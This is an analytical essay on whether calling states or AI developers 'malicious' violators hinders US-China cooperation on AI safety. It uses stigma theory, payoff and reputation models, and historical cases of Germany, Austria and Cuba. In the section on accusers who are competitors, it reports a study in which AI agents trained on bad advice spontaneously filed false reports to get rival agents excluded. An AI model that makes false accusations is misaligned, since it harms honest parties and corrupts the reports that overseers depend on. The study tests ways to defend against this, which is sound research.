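# Does Labelling States and Developers as Norm Violators Block Cooperation on AI Safety?

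## What it means to call a state or a company a norm violator

Governments, campaign groups and companies that object to another actor's conduct often also call the actor itself a rogue, a pariah or a malicious player. Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied how such labels affect individuals, mostly under the heading of stigma, and international relations scholars later applied the idea to states. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a government may condemn a rival's developers and also want that rival's help in handling an AI accident.

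In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, meaning training their own models on the outputs of American ones (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The same month, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Some of the accidents Washington would most want to hear about could begin inside the firms its own agencies had accused. Would the word "malicious" make Chinese officials and engineers report late, report less or stay silent, beyond the effect of everything else that divides the two countries?

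### From label to stigma

A label is a public statement that an actor is a violator by character or type. The labeller makes the statement about the target, and the audience is the third parties who accept or reject it, such as other governments, voters, investors and customers. A label may lead to stigma, a lasting loss of standing that occurs when an audience accepts the label and treats the target as set apart.

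The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the concept of stigma its modern form in his book *Stigma* (1963). He described an attribute so discrediting that it reduces its bearer "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". In *Conceptualizing Stigma*, Link and Phelan (2001) complained that later researchers had come to treat stigma as something inside the person, although Goffman had asked for it to be described in terms of relationships. They preferred the word "label" because somebody has to apply a label, and because the word leaves open whether the description is true. Women whose neighbours called them witches suffered real stigma without being witches. One can therefore ask how a label affects cooperation without first settling whether the target deserved it.

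Link and Phelan hold that stigma exists when four things happen together, and Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied their scheme to states. The term "rogue state", which US governments have used since the 1990s for hostile states said to stand outside international norms, illustrates all four. Labelling means picking out one difference among many and treating it as important. Several governments have sought nuclear weapons, for example, but US officials singled out a few of them. Stereotyping ties that difference to bad traits, in this case irrationality and indifference to threats. Separation divides the world into "us", the civilised states, and "them". Status loss and discrimination follow when other actors therefore exclude the target from talks, trade or institutions. Link and Phelan see signs of separation in everyday English, in which speakers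 say that a person *has* cancer but *is* a schizophrenic. Similarly, saying that a company "is a malicious actor" defines the company by the label, while saying that it "broke its contract" only describes something it did.

Many labels never get past the early steps of stigmatization. Adler-Nissen's example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt observers believe them to be. The ranking labels countries and affects how much aid they receive, but in her view it is not full stigma.

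Whether a label produces stigma also depends largely on power. Link and Phelan imagine psychiatric patients who call some of their doctors "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, and avoid them. The patients go through every step of stigmatizing the doctors, but the doctors lose nothing because the patients control nothing they need. Neither the United States nor China has enough power to make the whole world treat the other as an outcast. An American label could therefore produce real stigma among American voters and allied governments but hardly any elsewhere, so it is necessary to ask whose cooperation a label is supposed to affect.

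Adler-Nissen stresses that a stigmatised identity may stay "spoiled" after the behaviour has changed. If that holds for states and firms, a target that improves its behaviour may get little credit for it, and so has less reason to try.

### Four things that are easily confused with a label

A finding that a rule was broken identifies a rule, an act and some evidence, and usually implies a remedy. When North Korea blocked inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in early 1993, anyone could identify the agreement it was violating and what it had to do to comply. The label "rogue state" does not specify a violation or a remedy. *Is the United States Drifting Toward Rogue State Perception?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the term has no formal standing in international law and no agreed definition, so no tribunal can rule on whether a state is a rogue.

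A sanction is a material penalty, which governments can impose without saying anything about the target's character. They can also label a target without penalising it.

Criticism of a single act is the hardest to distinguish from labelling, because the only difference is whether the speaker condemns the act or the actor. That distinction weakens with repetition. The Small Wars Journal essay describes reputations for roguery that build up over many separate acts, so an audience can reach a judgement about the actor's character without any government announcing it.

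An enemy image is a belief that another actor is hostile and dangerous. It does not depend on a norm or a public statement. Two states can plan for war against each other while each regards the other as a legitimate member of the international community. Saunders's 2006 essay on the rogue-state debate, *Setting Boundaries*, cites the political theorist Hedley Bull on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow tended to speak of each other as heretics or outcasts but maintained diplomatic relations. Despite the enmity and the labels, neither superpower lost its standing as a party to deal with.

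Real cases mix these things, some nearly all of them. The US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which dates from 1979, formally records a finding about conduct, but it also triggers sanctions. Beck and Gerschewski (2009), in *On the Fringes of the International Community*, treat it as the basic reference point for deciding who counts as a rogue. Washington took Iraq off the list in 1982, when Saddam Hussein was fighting Iran, and put it back in 1990. A pure finding should not change with the labeller's alliances. The list is best read as a label with a sanction attached, so any study that uses it measures both at once.

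The distillation advisory is mixed in a different way. Its claim that the firms violated American companies' terms of use is a finding, which evidence could confirm or refute. Its claim that their activity is "malicious" and forms the core of their development strategy is much closer to a judgment about what kind of companies they are. A reader in Beijing could accept the finding but resent the judgment.

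In the 1970s, by contrast, some political scientists called Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea "pariah states". Saunders notes that the word then described these states' predicament, and that all of them except South Africa were US allies. Nobody was using the word to try to cast them out. Using the word therefore counts as labelling only if the speaker is also making an accusation.

### The history of "rogue state"

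The term "rogue state" first referred to governments' cruelty to their own people. Beck and Gerschewski trace its first public use to a 1979 *Washington Post* editorial about Pol Pot's Cambodia and Idi Amin's Uganda. During the 1980s the meaning shifted towards states' conduct abroad. *Rebels without a conscience* (Homolar 2011), a study of how the idea developed in US security policy, quotes President Reagan in 1985 on a "confederation of terrorist states" comprising Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua. Around the end of the Cold War, the accusations came to include weapons of mass destruction. Saunders counted the phrase in the Congressional Record and found one use in 1987 and a peak of 77 in 1999. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration soon brought it back.

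It has never been clear what the term covers, and scholars give different criteria. Saunders lists support for terrorism and the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. Homolar adds the abuse of a state's own population and regards it as the decisive marker, because US officials inferred from it that a regime would be reckless abroad too. Beck and Gerschewski name authoritarian rule and weapons, but they also cite a count of US officials' statements between 1993 and 2004. Weapons came up in more than 80 percent of cases, and internal repression mattered much less. That count is some evidence against Homolar's view but does not refute it, since officials may reason from repression without mentioning it.

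Saunders asks whether some states really lie outside normal international relations or whether "rogue" is a new name for the enemies of great powers. She answers that the world contains several possible international societies, each with its own conditions of membership. On this account, a state is a rogue only relative to the states that share the criteria. A powerful state can propose conditions, but other powerful states can decline them, as many European governments did. A former French ambassador wrote in 1995 that the notion of a rogue state had no equivalent in French political vocabulary, and through the 1990s several European countries pursued links with the governments that Washington wanted to isolate.

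Homolar attributes the idea of rogue states to politics in Washington. With the Soviet Union gone, the US defence establishment needed a reason to keep forces and budgets near their Cold War size, and it found one in dangerous smaller states. The 1990–91 Gulf War and the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–94 then made the threat credible to a wider public. Homolar cites a Senate vote in April 1992 against cutting a further $4.2 billion, less than 2 percent, from the military spending plan. The Republican leader Bob Dole said that Democrats had joined in rejecting the cut because enemies like Saddam Hussein arose unexpectedly. Some politicians admitted that jobs in their districts also weighed heavily. The term "rogue state" caught on later. Homolar found it in two US newspaper articles from 1992 and 129 from 1996.

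She does not deny that these states may have posed a serious threat, and Saunders cites the analyst Robert Litwak's judgement that, except in Cuba's case, the designation was based on tangible behaviour abroad. Both accounts can be right, because the governments did much of what Washington accused them of, but Washington chose which offenders to group together and what to call them. Pakistan stayed off the list even though it had nuclear weapons, an authoritarian government and, as Saunders notes, ties to several of the official rogues.

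The Small Wars Journal essay, an opinion piece by the attorney Michael Greif, argues that the United States now shows several of the habits that earned other states the label.

### Shaming that leaves a way back

Public condemnation does not have to exclude the offender. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of shaming. In reintegrative shaming, a community firmly condemns the act but still treats the offender as a member, and ends the matter with a gesture of forgiveness. In stigmatising shaming, nobody makes that gesture, and the offender becomes known mainly for the offence. Braithwaite expected reintegrative shaming to reduce reoffending and stigmatising shaming to increase it, because outcasts find company and self-respect among other outcasts.

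For states or firms, the reintegrative version would mean naming the breach, stating what would repair it, keeping official contact open in the meantime, and saying publicly when the matter is closed. Whether a label offers a way back does not depend on whether it criticises an act or the target's character. Criticism of a single act with no stated remedy gives the target no clear way to resolve it, while a government on a terrorism list may be able to earn removal. The US took Libya off its list after Libya gave up its weapons programmes, though its rule was as authoritarian as before.

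It is uncertain how far the theory applies to states and companies. Braithwaite had in mind people shamed by those they depend on, such as family, neighbours and colleagues. A Chinese AI company may care far more about its customers and its own government than about what American officials think of it.

### What cooperation would consist of, and what it would mean to block it

Cooperation on AI safety norms covers at least four activities, and they ask for very different amounts of trust.

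Incident reporting requires the least, but it still takes more than a telephone line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably employ technical staff. He suggests that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example if an AI system unintentionally launched a cyberattack that forced a hospital to close.

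Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports the same speech. Testers can share methods without sharing models, but explaining what a test looks for also reveals something about what their own systems can do.

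Limits on dangerous development would require each side to give up something it believes the other might secretly keep. Each side would therefore want outsiders to inspect the other's computing facilities, training records or models. Inspection exposes commercial and military secrets, so a government that has told its public that the other side steals technology will find it especially hard to let that side's inspectors in.

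A label could damage any of these in several ways, and blocking is only one of them. A label *blocks* cooperation if, while it stands, the parties never reach an agreement they would otherwise have reached. It *makes cooperation harder* if they still reach the agreement but someone has to accept a greater burden, such as criticism at home or extra concessions to a target that feels insulted. It *delays* cooperation if the same agreement arrives later, which may be nearly as bad when the technology is moving fast. It *narrows* cooperation if the parties settle for fewer subjects or weaker duties, for example a warning line without shared tests or inspection. More than one of these can happen in a single negotiation.

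Each of these is a comparison with what would have happened without the label. The two governments agreed in principle on a channel in September, so the word "malicious" did not prevent that step. The experts VOA interviewed expected incident notification but no comprehensive governance of AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that these limited results were already close to the most the relationship would allow. He pointed to competition, since China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up. Competition alone could have kept the agreement this narrow, even without the label.

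### Separating the label from the conduct

Labelled actors usually behave worse than others before anyone labels them. If they then cooperate less, their earlier conduct may fully explain it. They may have different goals, or other states may distrust them because of what they did.

An invented example shows how much a simple comparison can overstate a label's effect. Suppose governments without a label accept nine out of ten safety agreements that others offer them, and labelled governments accept four. If the labelled governments, given their aims and record, would have accepted only five without the label, then the label prevented one agreement, and the other four in the gap would have been lost anyway. Researchers can't observe how many agreements labelled governments would have accepted without the label, so they have to estimate it, and most disagreements about the effects of labels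 are about how to do that.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of a label from the effect of conduct is to assign the label at random. Link and Phelan describe a 1987 experiment in which Link and colleagues gave respondents written sketches of a person, described in a random half as a former mental patient and in the rest as a former back-pain patient. Respondents who believed mental patients were dangerous rejected the supposed mental patient, but that belief did not affect how they treated the supposed back-pain patient. Because the labels were random, differences in the person's conduct cannot explain the result. Researchers cannot, however, randomly assign the label "rogue" to governments. They can vary what survey respondents read about a state, but from this they learn something about voters and very little about how the labelled state's officials would respond.

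Outside experiments, the best evidence comes from states whose label did not match their conduct. Pakistan escaped the label despite its conduct, while Cuba and Burma were labelled although they were not at the forefront of those seeking weapons of mass destruction. These comparisons are useful but far from controlled, because labellers have reasons for their exceptions. Beck and Gerschewski observe that Pakistan was helping the United States against terrorism, and that Iraq in the 1980s was containing Iran. Washington seems to have spared the governments whose help it wanted. Expected cooperation may therefore have influenced who was labelled, which could explain part of the link between labels and poor cooperation.

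A study can also correct too much for conduct. If a label provokes its target into behaving worse, and that behaviour ruins the talks, the label caused some of the damage. A study that controls for everything the target did after being labelled will miss this effect. The fair comparison is between actors whose conduct was similar up to the moment of labelling. Even then, the record is hard to read neutrally. Homolar's point about international crises applies to conduct in general. Officials have to interpret an event before it counts as a threat, and they tend to interpret it in light of what they already believe about the state involved.

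## Models of how a label changes the choice to cooperate

A researcher can use a formal model to compare the same actor with and without a label, but the researcher also chooses the model's numbers.

### Two parties and one agreement

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when two competing AI companies would both invest properly in safety, although each could move faster by cutting corners. A company's payoff is *a* if both restrain themselves, *b* if it restrains itself and the other cheats, *c* if it cheats a restrained partner, and *d* if neither holds back. If *p* is the chance that the other company complies, restraint is the better choice when

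*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Five conditions therefore favour cooperation: high trust (a high *p*), a large shared upside (*a*), low exposure if the other side cheats (a *b* that is not too bad), a low advantage from cheating (a small *c*), and a shared downside if nobody cooperates (a small *d*). The same calculation applies to governments, and a label can change any term in it.

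In an invented example, a government is deciding whether to accept limits on dangerous AI development alongside a rival. Restraint is worth 10 to the government if the rival complies and −5 if the rival cheats, while no restraint is worth 2 whatever the rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival complies, restraint is worth 15*p* − 5 on average, which is more than 2 when *p* is above 7/15, or about 0.47. The government initially puts *p* at 0.6, which makes restraint worth 4, so it accepts the limits.

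The first possible effect of labelling the rival a malicious violator is on trust. If officials conclude that the rival is likely to cheat, *p* falls. A fall to 0.5 leaves restraint worth 2.5, which is still enough. *p* may fall further because, as Askell and colleagues point out, a company that sees another trusting it less has reason to trust less in return. But a label should change *p* only for people who learn something from it. The agency that wrote the accusation already had the evidence, so its estimate may not change at all, while a distant ally's might change a lot.

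A label can also add an audience cost, which is political damage a leader suffers at home. Political scientists mostly use the term for the damage leaders suffer when they back down from a public threat. A leader who tells voters that a rival is malicious and then signs an agreement with it is in a similar position, and opponents can quote the leader's own words. The damage falls on the leader personally, so it can stop an agreement that would benefit the country. It is probably greatest for the government that used the label and close to zero for governments that never did.

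Suppose the audience cost is 1.5, and the leader bears it whether or not the rival complies. Restraint is then worth 1.5 less in either case, and the required chance of compliance rises to 8.5/15, or 0.57. A government that still puts *p* at 0.6 accepts the limits. But if *p* has also fallen to 0.5, restraint is worth only 1, and the government refuses. Neither effect alone would have blocked the agreement, so a study that measured only the loss of trust or only the audience cost could wrongly find the label harmless.

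Survey experiments can test whether voters really punish leaders for negotiating with a labelled target. If they do, the punishment could still help cooperation in one way, because a leader who accepts criticism at home in order to negotiate gives the target some reason to believe the offer is serious.

A label could also increase enmity, which Askell and colleagues expect to make cooperation harder. They refer to an earlier model of AI races by Armstrong and others, in which companies differ in how much they mind losing to each other. In the example, a government that has come to see its rival as malicious might value being cheated at −8 instead of −5. It would then need a *p* of 0.56, almost as high as with the audience cost.

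### The target's side of the calculation

The target makes the same calculation, with *p* now standing for the chance that the labeller will comply. Here a label can encourage cooperation if it leads customers and governments to avoid violators, because that lowers the payoff from going without restraint. If that payoff falls by 3, from 2 to −1, the target needs a *p* of only 4/15, or about 0.27, to cooperate. The label has reduced both the advantage from cheating and the payoff when nobody cooperates, which is how Askell and colleagues expect fines, liability and lost custom to affect companies. The same label can therefore make the target more willing to cooperate and its partner less willing.

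This depends on the target expecting the penalty to end when its conduct improves. If the stigma stays, as Adler-Nissen warns it may, the target loses 3 whatever it does, and its threshold goes back to 0.47. The label then leaves the target worse off but no more willing to cooperate, which is the formal case for reintegrative shaming. A permanent label might still deter governments that have not yet been labelled, since they can avoid the penalty by behaving well. A labeller may accept a worse relationship with one target to deter others.

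The example also assumes that cheating a restrained partner yields only 2. If it yields 12 instead, because the cheat gains a commanding lead in AI, restraint is never worthwhile, however high *p* is, and nobody would cooperate even without a label. A penalty of 3 for going without restraint makes cooperation possible, but only if *p* is at least 0.8. Cooperation in such a race therefore requires both punishment and a great deal of trust, and a label may destroy that trust. Askell and colleagues think that a close contest between leading developers pushes payoffs in this direction.

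They mostly treat companies as if profit were all that companies cared about, but they do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Calling a developer malicious could be self-fulfilling too. If the developer expects others to assume the worst of it whatever it does, its spending on safety earns it less trust.

### How third parties judge those who deal with a violator

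When more than two parties are involved, a government also has to consider how others will treat it if it helps a labelled state. Biologists and economists study this as indirect reciprocity, in which third parties help those with good reputations and withhold help from those with bad ones.

In the standard model, two players meet at random. One of them, the donor, can give up something small to give the other a larger benefit. Observers then mark the donor good or bad, and most players help only those they consider good. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) describes four rules for marking donors that are common in this research. Under all four, observers mark a donor with a good partner as good for helping and bad for refusing. The rules differ in how observers mark a donor whose partner is bad.

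| Rule | A donor who helps a bad partner becomes | A donor who refuses a bad partner becomes | How a bad player becomes good again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | by helping anyone |
| Simple standing | good | good | by helping a good partner, or by doing anything at all to a bad one |
| Stern judging | bad | good | by helping a good partner or refusing a bad one |
| Shunning | bad | bad | only by helping a good partner |

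A government that shares safety tests with a labelled state would keep its good reputation under image scoring or simple standing and lose it under stern judging or shunning. As *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains, image scoring cannot distinguish a donor who refuses to help a cheat from one who exploits a good partner. Players therefore have a reason to keep helping cheats to protect their own scores. Under shunning, by contrast, anyone who meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation, whatever they do.

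Under stern judging, a player with a bad reputation can regain a good one in a single move, even though the rule looks harsh. *Stern-Judging* (2006) found in simulations that the rule beat its competitors, and attributes its success partly to this quick recovery.

That route back may not exist in diplomacy. In these models only the donor's reputation changes, so a good player can accept help from a bad one at no risk. But most agreements on AI safety require both sides to give something. A government in good standing would have to help the labelled state in the same transaction, and under stern judging or shunning it would lose its own good standing by doing so. The labelled state could then find no partner willing to accept the help that would restore its reputation.

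A rule called "staying" avoids this problem. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, define it so that observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged whenever the recipient has a bad reputation. Dealing with a violator then neither harms nor improves the donor's reputation. Governments could apply a similar rule to an incident channel by agreeing not to treat its use as a sign of what they think of each other.

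### What happens when observers disagree

Early work on these rules assumed that everyone shares one opinion of each player. Under that assumption, eight rules known as the "leading eight", which include simple standing and stern judging, sustain cooperation. The audience for an American label on a Chinese company does not share one opinion of that company.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki illustrate how one mistake spreads when people judge privately. For example, suppose three governments all think well of each other until the third wrongly concludes that the second has broken a promise, and refuses to help it. The first still trusts the second, so it judges the third as bad for refusing to help a good partner. The second and third now each have a bad reputation with at least one other government, though neither meant to cheat.

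*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated this for all of the leading eight. Each player kept its own opinions, saw 90 percent of other players' interactions, and misread 5 percent of what it saw. Under stern judging, reputations eventually became random, and players who always cooperated were no better regarded than players who never did. Players could then copy whichever strategies earned the most, with help giving the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Where the rule was stern judging or simple standing, players who never cooperated took over more than 99 percent of the time. The "staying" rule did somewhat better and was in use about a quarter of the time. Only one rule, "consistent standing", usually won. It resembles stern judging, except that two bad players who meet are supposed to help each other.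 Even then, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's later paper is more favourable to simple standing. They analysed all 16 possible rules that depend on the donor's act and the partner's reputation, to find which ones, once adopted by everyone, can resist a small group using a different rule. Simple standing could do so over a fairly wide range of conditions. With one judgement in ten mistaken, it was stable when the benefit of help was three times its cost, but not when the benefit barely exceeded the cost or was twenty times as large. Shunning was stable only in a narrow range, and stern judging never was. These results conflict less with Hilbe and colleagues' paper than they appear to, because the populations in that paper could fall into universal defection and had to recover from it. Hilbe and colleagues noted that simple standing copes badly when defectors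 are already in the majority, so it seems to be a good rule for preserving cooperation but a poor one for starting it.

Punishing those who deal with a labelled violator works only when the audience agrees on who the violators are. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) likewise finds that stern judging cannot sustain cooperation when each person judges others privately, and models a public institution that gives everyone the same verdict. An international inspectorate could provide shared verdicts on AI if both sides accepted its findings.

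Governments usually disagree along bloc lines. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, modelled a population of two groups whose members agree among themselves but may disagree with the other group. Players came to favour their own group, most strongly under stern judging, even though their strategies included no rule to do so.

The same paper examines what happens when players judge a whole group by one member. This could happen to Chinese AI developers if foreign customers and officials extend the accusation against six of them to all the rest. In the model, an observer watches one randomly chosen member and gives everyone in the group that member's reputation. When players relied on group reputations for about two-thirds of their decisions, cooperation became unstable and the only lasting outcome was everyone defecting. A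 member who behaved well was unlikely to be the one observed, so its good conduct hardly affected how others treated it. Players could also keep using group reputations even after accurate information about individuals had become so easy to get that everyone would have been better off without group reputations.

Relying on group reputations increased cooperation when players could not switch to permanent defection and group reputations were more widely shared than individual ones, because it reduced disagreement. But when players could make that switch, defectors could easily take over a population that relied on group reputations.

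### Bad publicity as a substitute for regulation

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the best modelling case for labelling AI developers. It models a market without regulators, in which developers make either a safe product, which costs them extra, or an unsafe one. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose twice as much from adopting an unsafe one. A user can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two kinds of media. Good media identify a developer as safe or unsafe with 90 percent accuracy, but following them costs the user something. Bad media are free but right only half the time.

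The payoffs explain why labels can work here. Adoption is worth 0.4 to a developer, and safety reduces its payoff by 0.1. If all users followed good media, a safe developer would earn 0.26 per round on average and an unsafe one 0.04. If the media's accuracy dropped to 60 percent, the figures would be 0.14 and 0.16, so an unsafe developer would earn more.

In the full model, users and developers gradually adopt whatever strategies do best. When both populations started from an even mix of strategies, good media sustained high levels of cooperation, meaning that developers made safe products and users adopted them. Cooperation collapsed if media reports were too inaccurate, if the cost of following good media exceeded about 0.35, or if the cost of safety exceeded about 0.25. It also depended on the starting point, surviving in a run that began with 50 percent of developers making safe products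 but dying out in a run with the same settings that began with 45 percent. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6 percent led to a state with no safe products and no users. Cooperation fared better in simulations with small populations, because occasional random changes of strategy let them escape from that state.

Even successful populations went through cycles. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for good media and adopted every product, which weakened the deterrent against unsafe development. Unsafe developers then took advantage of users until they began following good media again.

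This supports the idea that labels can make developers behave better, but only when the labels track current conduct. In the model, a developer that switches to safe products gets a favourable media report nine times out of ten, and no stigma remains from its past conduct. The model also has no biased outlets and covers only harm to a product's own users. Those users have a reason to avoid the developer of an unsafe product, but people who benefit from a cheap AI product may not if its dangers fall on others.

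### When the accuser is a competitor

In the media model, reporters gain nothing from getting a verdict wrong, but an accuser who competes with the accused may gain a lot. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this with AI systems in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbot services, and fishing in a shared lake. Agents could report each other for breaking rules, and penalised agents were excluded and earned nothing more. Half the agents were well behaved. In the main tests, the other half had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

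At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The badly trained agents broke more rules, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports without being trained or told to. Honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt argue that overfishing harms all the other agents, so each benefits from reporting the real culprits, whereas in marketing an agent gains by removing any competitor. An AI company that accuses a rival of unsafe or dishonest practice may want both to stop a real harm and to remove a competitor.

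The researchers then tested several remedies. Checking each report with a small AI model before acting on it helped in every setting. Excluding agents whose reports turned out to be false worked well against blatant abuse, but in one test it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents also make mistakes. The most reliable system kept a record of each agent's accuracy, gave less weight to agents with poor records, and lowered an accuser's credibility more with each further false report. It came first or second among five systems in 11 of 12 tests. Accusations seem to be a safer basis for exclusion when someone checks them and accusers lose credibility for being wrong. But removal was permanent in these simulations, so they cannot show whether an excluded agent would have cooperated later.

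### How far the models go

The models show ways a label could block or promote cooperation, and the conditions under which it would matter. In the invented example, a label that lowers trust by 0.1 and carries an audience cost of 1.5 changes the government's decision only if *p* started between 0.47 and 0.67. The government would have refused anyway if *p* started below that range, and still agrees if it started above.

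These models cannot show how large the effects are in practice. Nobody has measured how likely Washington and Beijing each think it is that the other would keep an agreement on AI, so it is unknown whether either government's estimate is in the range where a label would determine whether it cooperates. Most of the reputation models assume large populations of anonymous players who meet at random and are either good or bad. The United States and China deal with each other constantly, know a great deal about each other's past conduct, and cannot replace each other with a better partner.

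## Case studies of how labelled states respond

In most of those models, a labelled player can only cooperate or refuse. A labelled government can also dispute the label, and how it does so affects which agreements it can still make. Most of the evidence on this comes from historical case studies, especially Adler-Nissen's article on Germany, Austria and Cuba.

### Three responses and what they depend on

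Adler-Nissen argues that labelled states actively try to change how others see them, whereas earlier research on international norms mostly treated governments as pupils whom other states and organisations teach or persuade. She describes three ways states respond. In stigma recognition, the state accepts that it broke the norm and works to regain its standing. In stigma rejection, it accepts the norm but denies having broken it. In counter-stigmatisation, it takes pride in the label or turns the accusation against the labeller.

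A state's response depends partly on whether it shares the norm and respects the labeller's moral authority. A government that has failed by its own standards wants to be readmitted, while one that never held those standards has more reason to seek support from other outcast states. Resources also matter, since a poor country recovering from civil war may have to adopt international norms to rebuild its economy, while a very powerful state may feel free to ignore the shaming. Governments can also combine several responses, or change course after an argument at home.

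Finally, the argument holds that the labeller needs other states to treat the target as an outcast. If they decline, attention may shift to whether the labeller had the right to make the accusation, and the labeller can end up looking like the violator.

### Germany: recognition

In 1945 the Allies treated Germans as outcasts. General Eisenhower forbade his troops to fraternise with them, and until that summer soldiers were not even supposed to speak to German children. The Allies also took away Germany's right to its own foreign and defence policy.

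West Germany sought acceptance from the countries that had defeated it. It eventually made a public reckoning with Nazism part of national life, through Holocaust memorials, Jewish museums and a fierce dispute among historians in the 1980s. Cooperation became almost complete. West Germany helped found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955, and after unification Germany replaced its currency with the euro. When Poland's prime minister argued in 2007 that his country deserved more EU votes because the Nazis had killed so many Poles, other members rebuked Poland.

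West Germany is the best case of a label followed by cooperation, but it rejoined the West before it faced up to Nazi crimes. By Adler-Nissen's own account, its leaders in the early postwar years treated Nazism as an aberration and avoided discussing its crimes, which became a serious political issue only in the 1980s, about 30 years after the country joined the main Western institutions. She also thinks its isolation would probably have lasted longer without the Cold War. Western governments seem to have readmitted West Germany mainly because they needed it against the Soviet Union. Its later contrition may better explain why they came to trust it with a larger role.

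East Germany had the same past as West Germany, but its propaganda portrayed East Germans as heroic resisters of Nazism and only West Germans as perpetrators. That past cannot explain why the two states responded so differently. A likelier explanation is that they depended on the approval of different blocs, which fits Adler-Nissen's argument.

Recognition also limited Germany's military cooperation with its allies. For decades German leaders held that their country could never again be militarily active, even when its allies might have wanted its help. The Constitutional Court did not allow German troops to join international missions until 1994, and Germany took part in NATO's Kosovo operation in 1999.

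### Austria: rejection

In early 2000 the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government as junior partner. The party's leader, Jörg Haider, had praised Hitler's employment policies and called Nazi concentration camps "punishment centres". The other 14 EU members froze bilateral government contacts, stopped supporting Austrian candidates for international posts, and boycotted school trips, cultural exchanges and military exercises. Media across Europe described the whole country as xenophobic. At a summit in Portugal, leaders skipped the usual group photograph because several did not want to be seen beside the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel.

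Austria's government insisted that it shared Europe's democratic values and had done nothing to betray them. Denmark and other small members increasingly sympathised, because they disliked larger countries punishing a government that voters had chosen. The 14 then asked three "wise men" to report on Austria. The report found that the measures had offended Austrian voters and strengthened the Freedom Party, and that Austria remained committed to European values. It also declared the measures effective, which allowed the 14 to lift them after seven months, while the Freedom Party was still in government.

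Much of the EU's ordinary work with Austria could continue. The 14 other member states had acted outside the EU treaties, and the European Commission said it would cut working relations only if Austria breached the treaties. But Schüssel threatened to veto the admission of new members until the measures ended, so the label put an agreement on a different subject at risk.

Adler-Nissen says the affair ended the EU's broad popularity in Austria, and that labelling may have entrenched the far right, which held about a third of the seats in parliament after the 2008 election. The electoral evidence for entrenchment is weak, because the Freedom Party's vote fell from 27 percent in 1999 to 10 percent in 2002 before it recovered, and many other events in those years could have affected the results.

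The affair also made European leaders want clearer rules. Adler-Nissen points to the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, which sets out how the EU can act against a member that breaches its values. In 2012 the Commission objected to three specific Hungarian reforms, affecting the central bank, judges' retirement age and the data protection authority. Hungary could tell what it had to change, whereas Austria in 2000 could satisfy its critics only by changing its government.

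### Cuba: counter-stigmatisation

The United States broke off relations with Cuba in 1961, engineered its expulsion from the Organization of American States in 1962, and imposed a full trade embargo. The US Helms-Burton Act of 1996 called Cuba's government a tyranny and increased the penalties on foreign companies that traded with Cuba.

Cuban leaders presented their defiance of Washington as a virtue and accused it of worse crimes. In 2004 the American mission in Havana put up Christmas lights that included the number 75, for the 75 dissidents Cuba had arrested the year before. Cuba responded by putting up billboards outside the mission that showed American soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

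Cuba found partners elsewhere, relying on the Soviet bloc until the end of the Cold War and, from 2004, on the Bolivarian Alliance, under which Venezuela supplied oil and Cuba sent medical staff and teachers. It took over leadership of the Non-Aligned Movement in 2006. When the OAS agreed to readmit Cuba in 2009, Fidel Castro still wanted nothing to do with it. Adler-Nissen adds that this response requires economic strength or allies, so a poor, isolated country could not easily copy it.

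She concludes that Washington had made itself the transgressor. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo for the eighteenth year in a row, by 187 votes to 3. But most of her evidence concerns the embargo, particularly the US attempt to control foreign companies. Canada's foreign minister objected to Congress telling other countries how to treat a third country. A government could consider Cuba a tyranny and still vote against the embargo, so the vote is weak evidence of whether other governments accepted the label.

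Adler-Nissen's account ends in 2009. In 2013, US and Cuban officials began secret talks, although Cuba had been on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1982. The two presidents announced in December 2014 that they would restore relations. Barack Obama took Cuba off the list in May 2015, and the embassies reopened in July. The label did not prevent negotiation, though it probably gave both governments a reason to keep the talks secret. Cuba had also pressed for the label's removal before the embassies opened.

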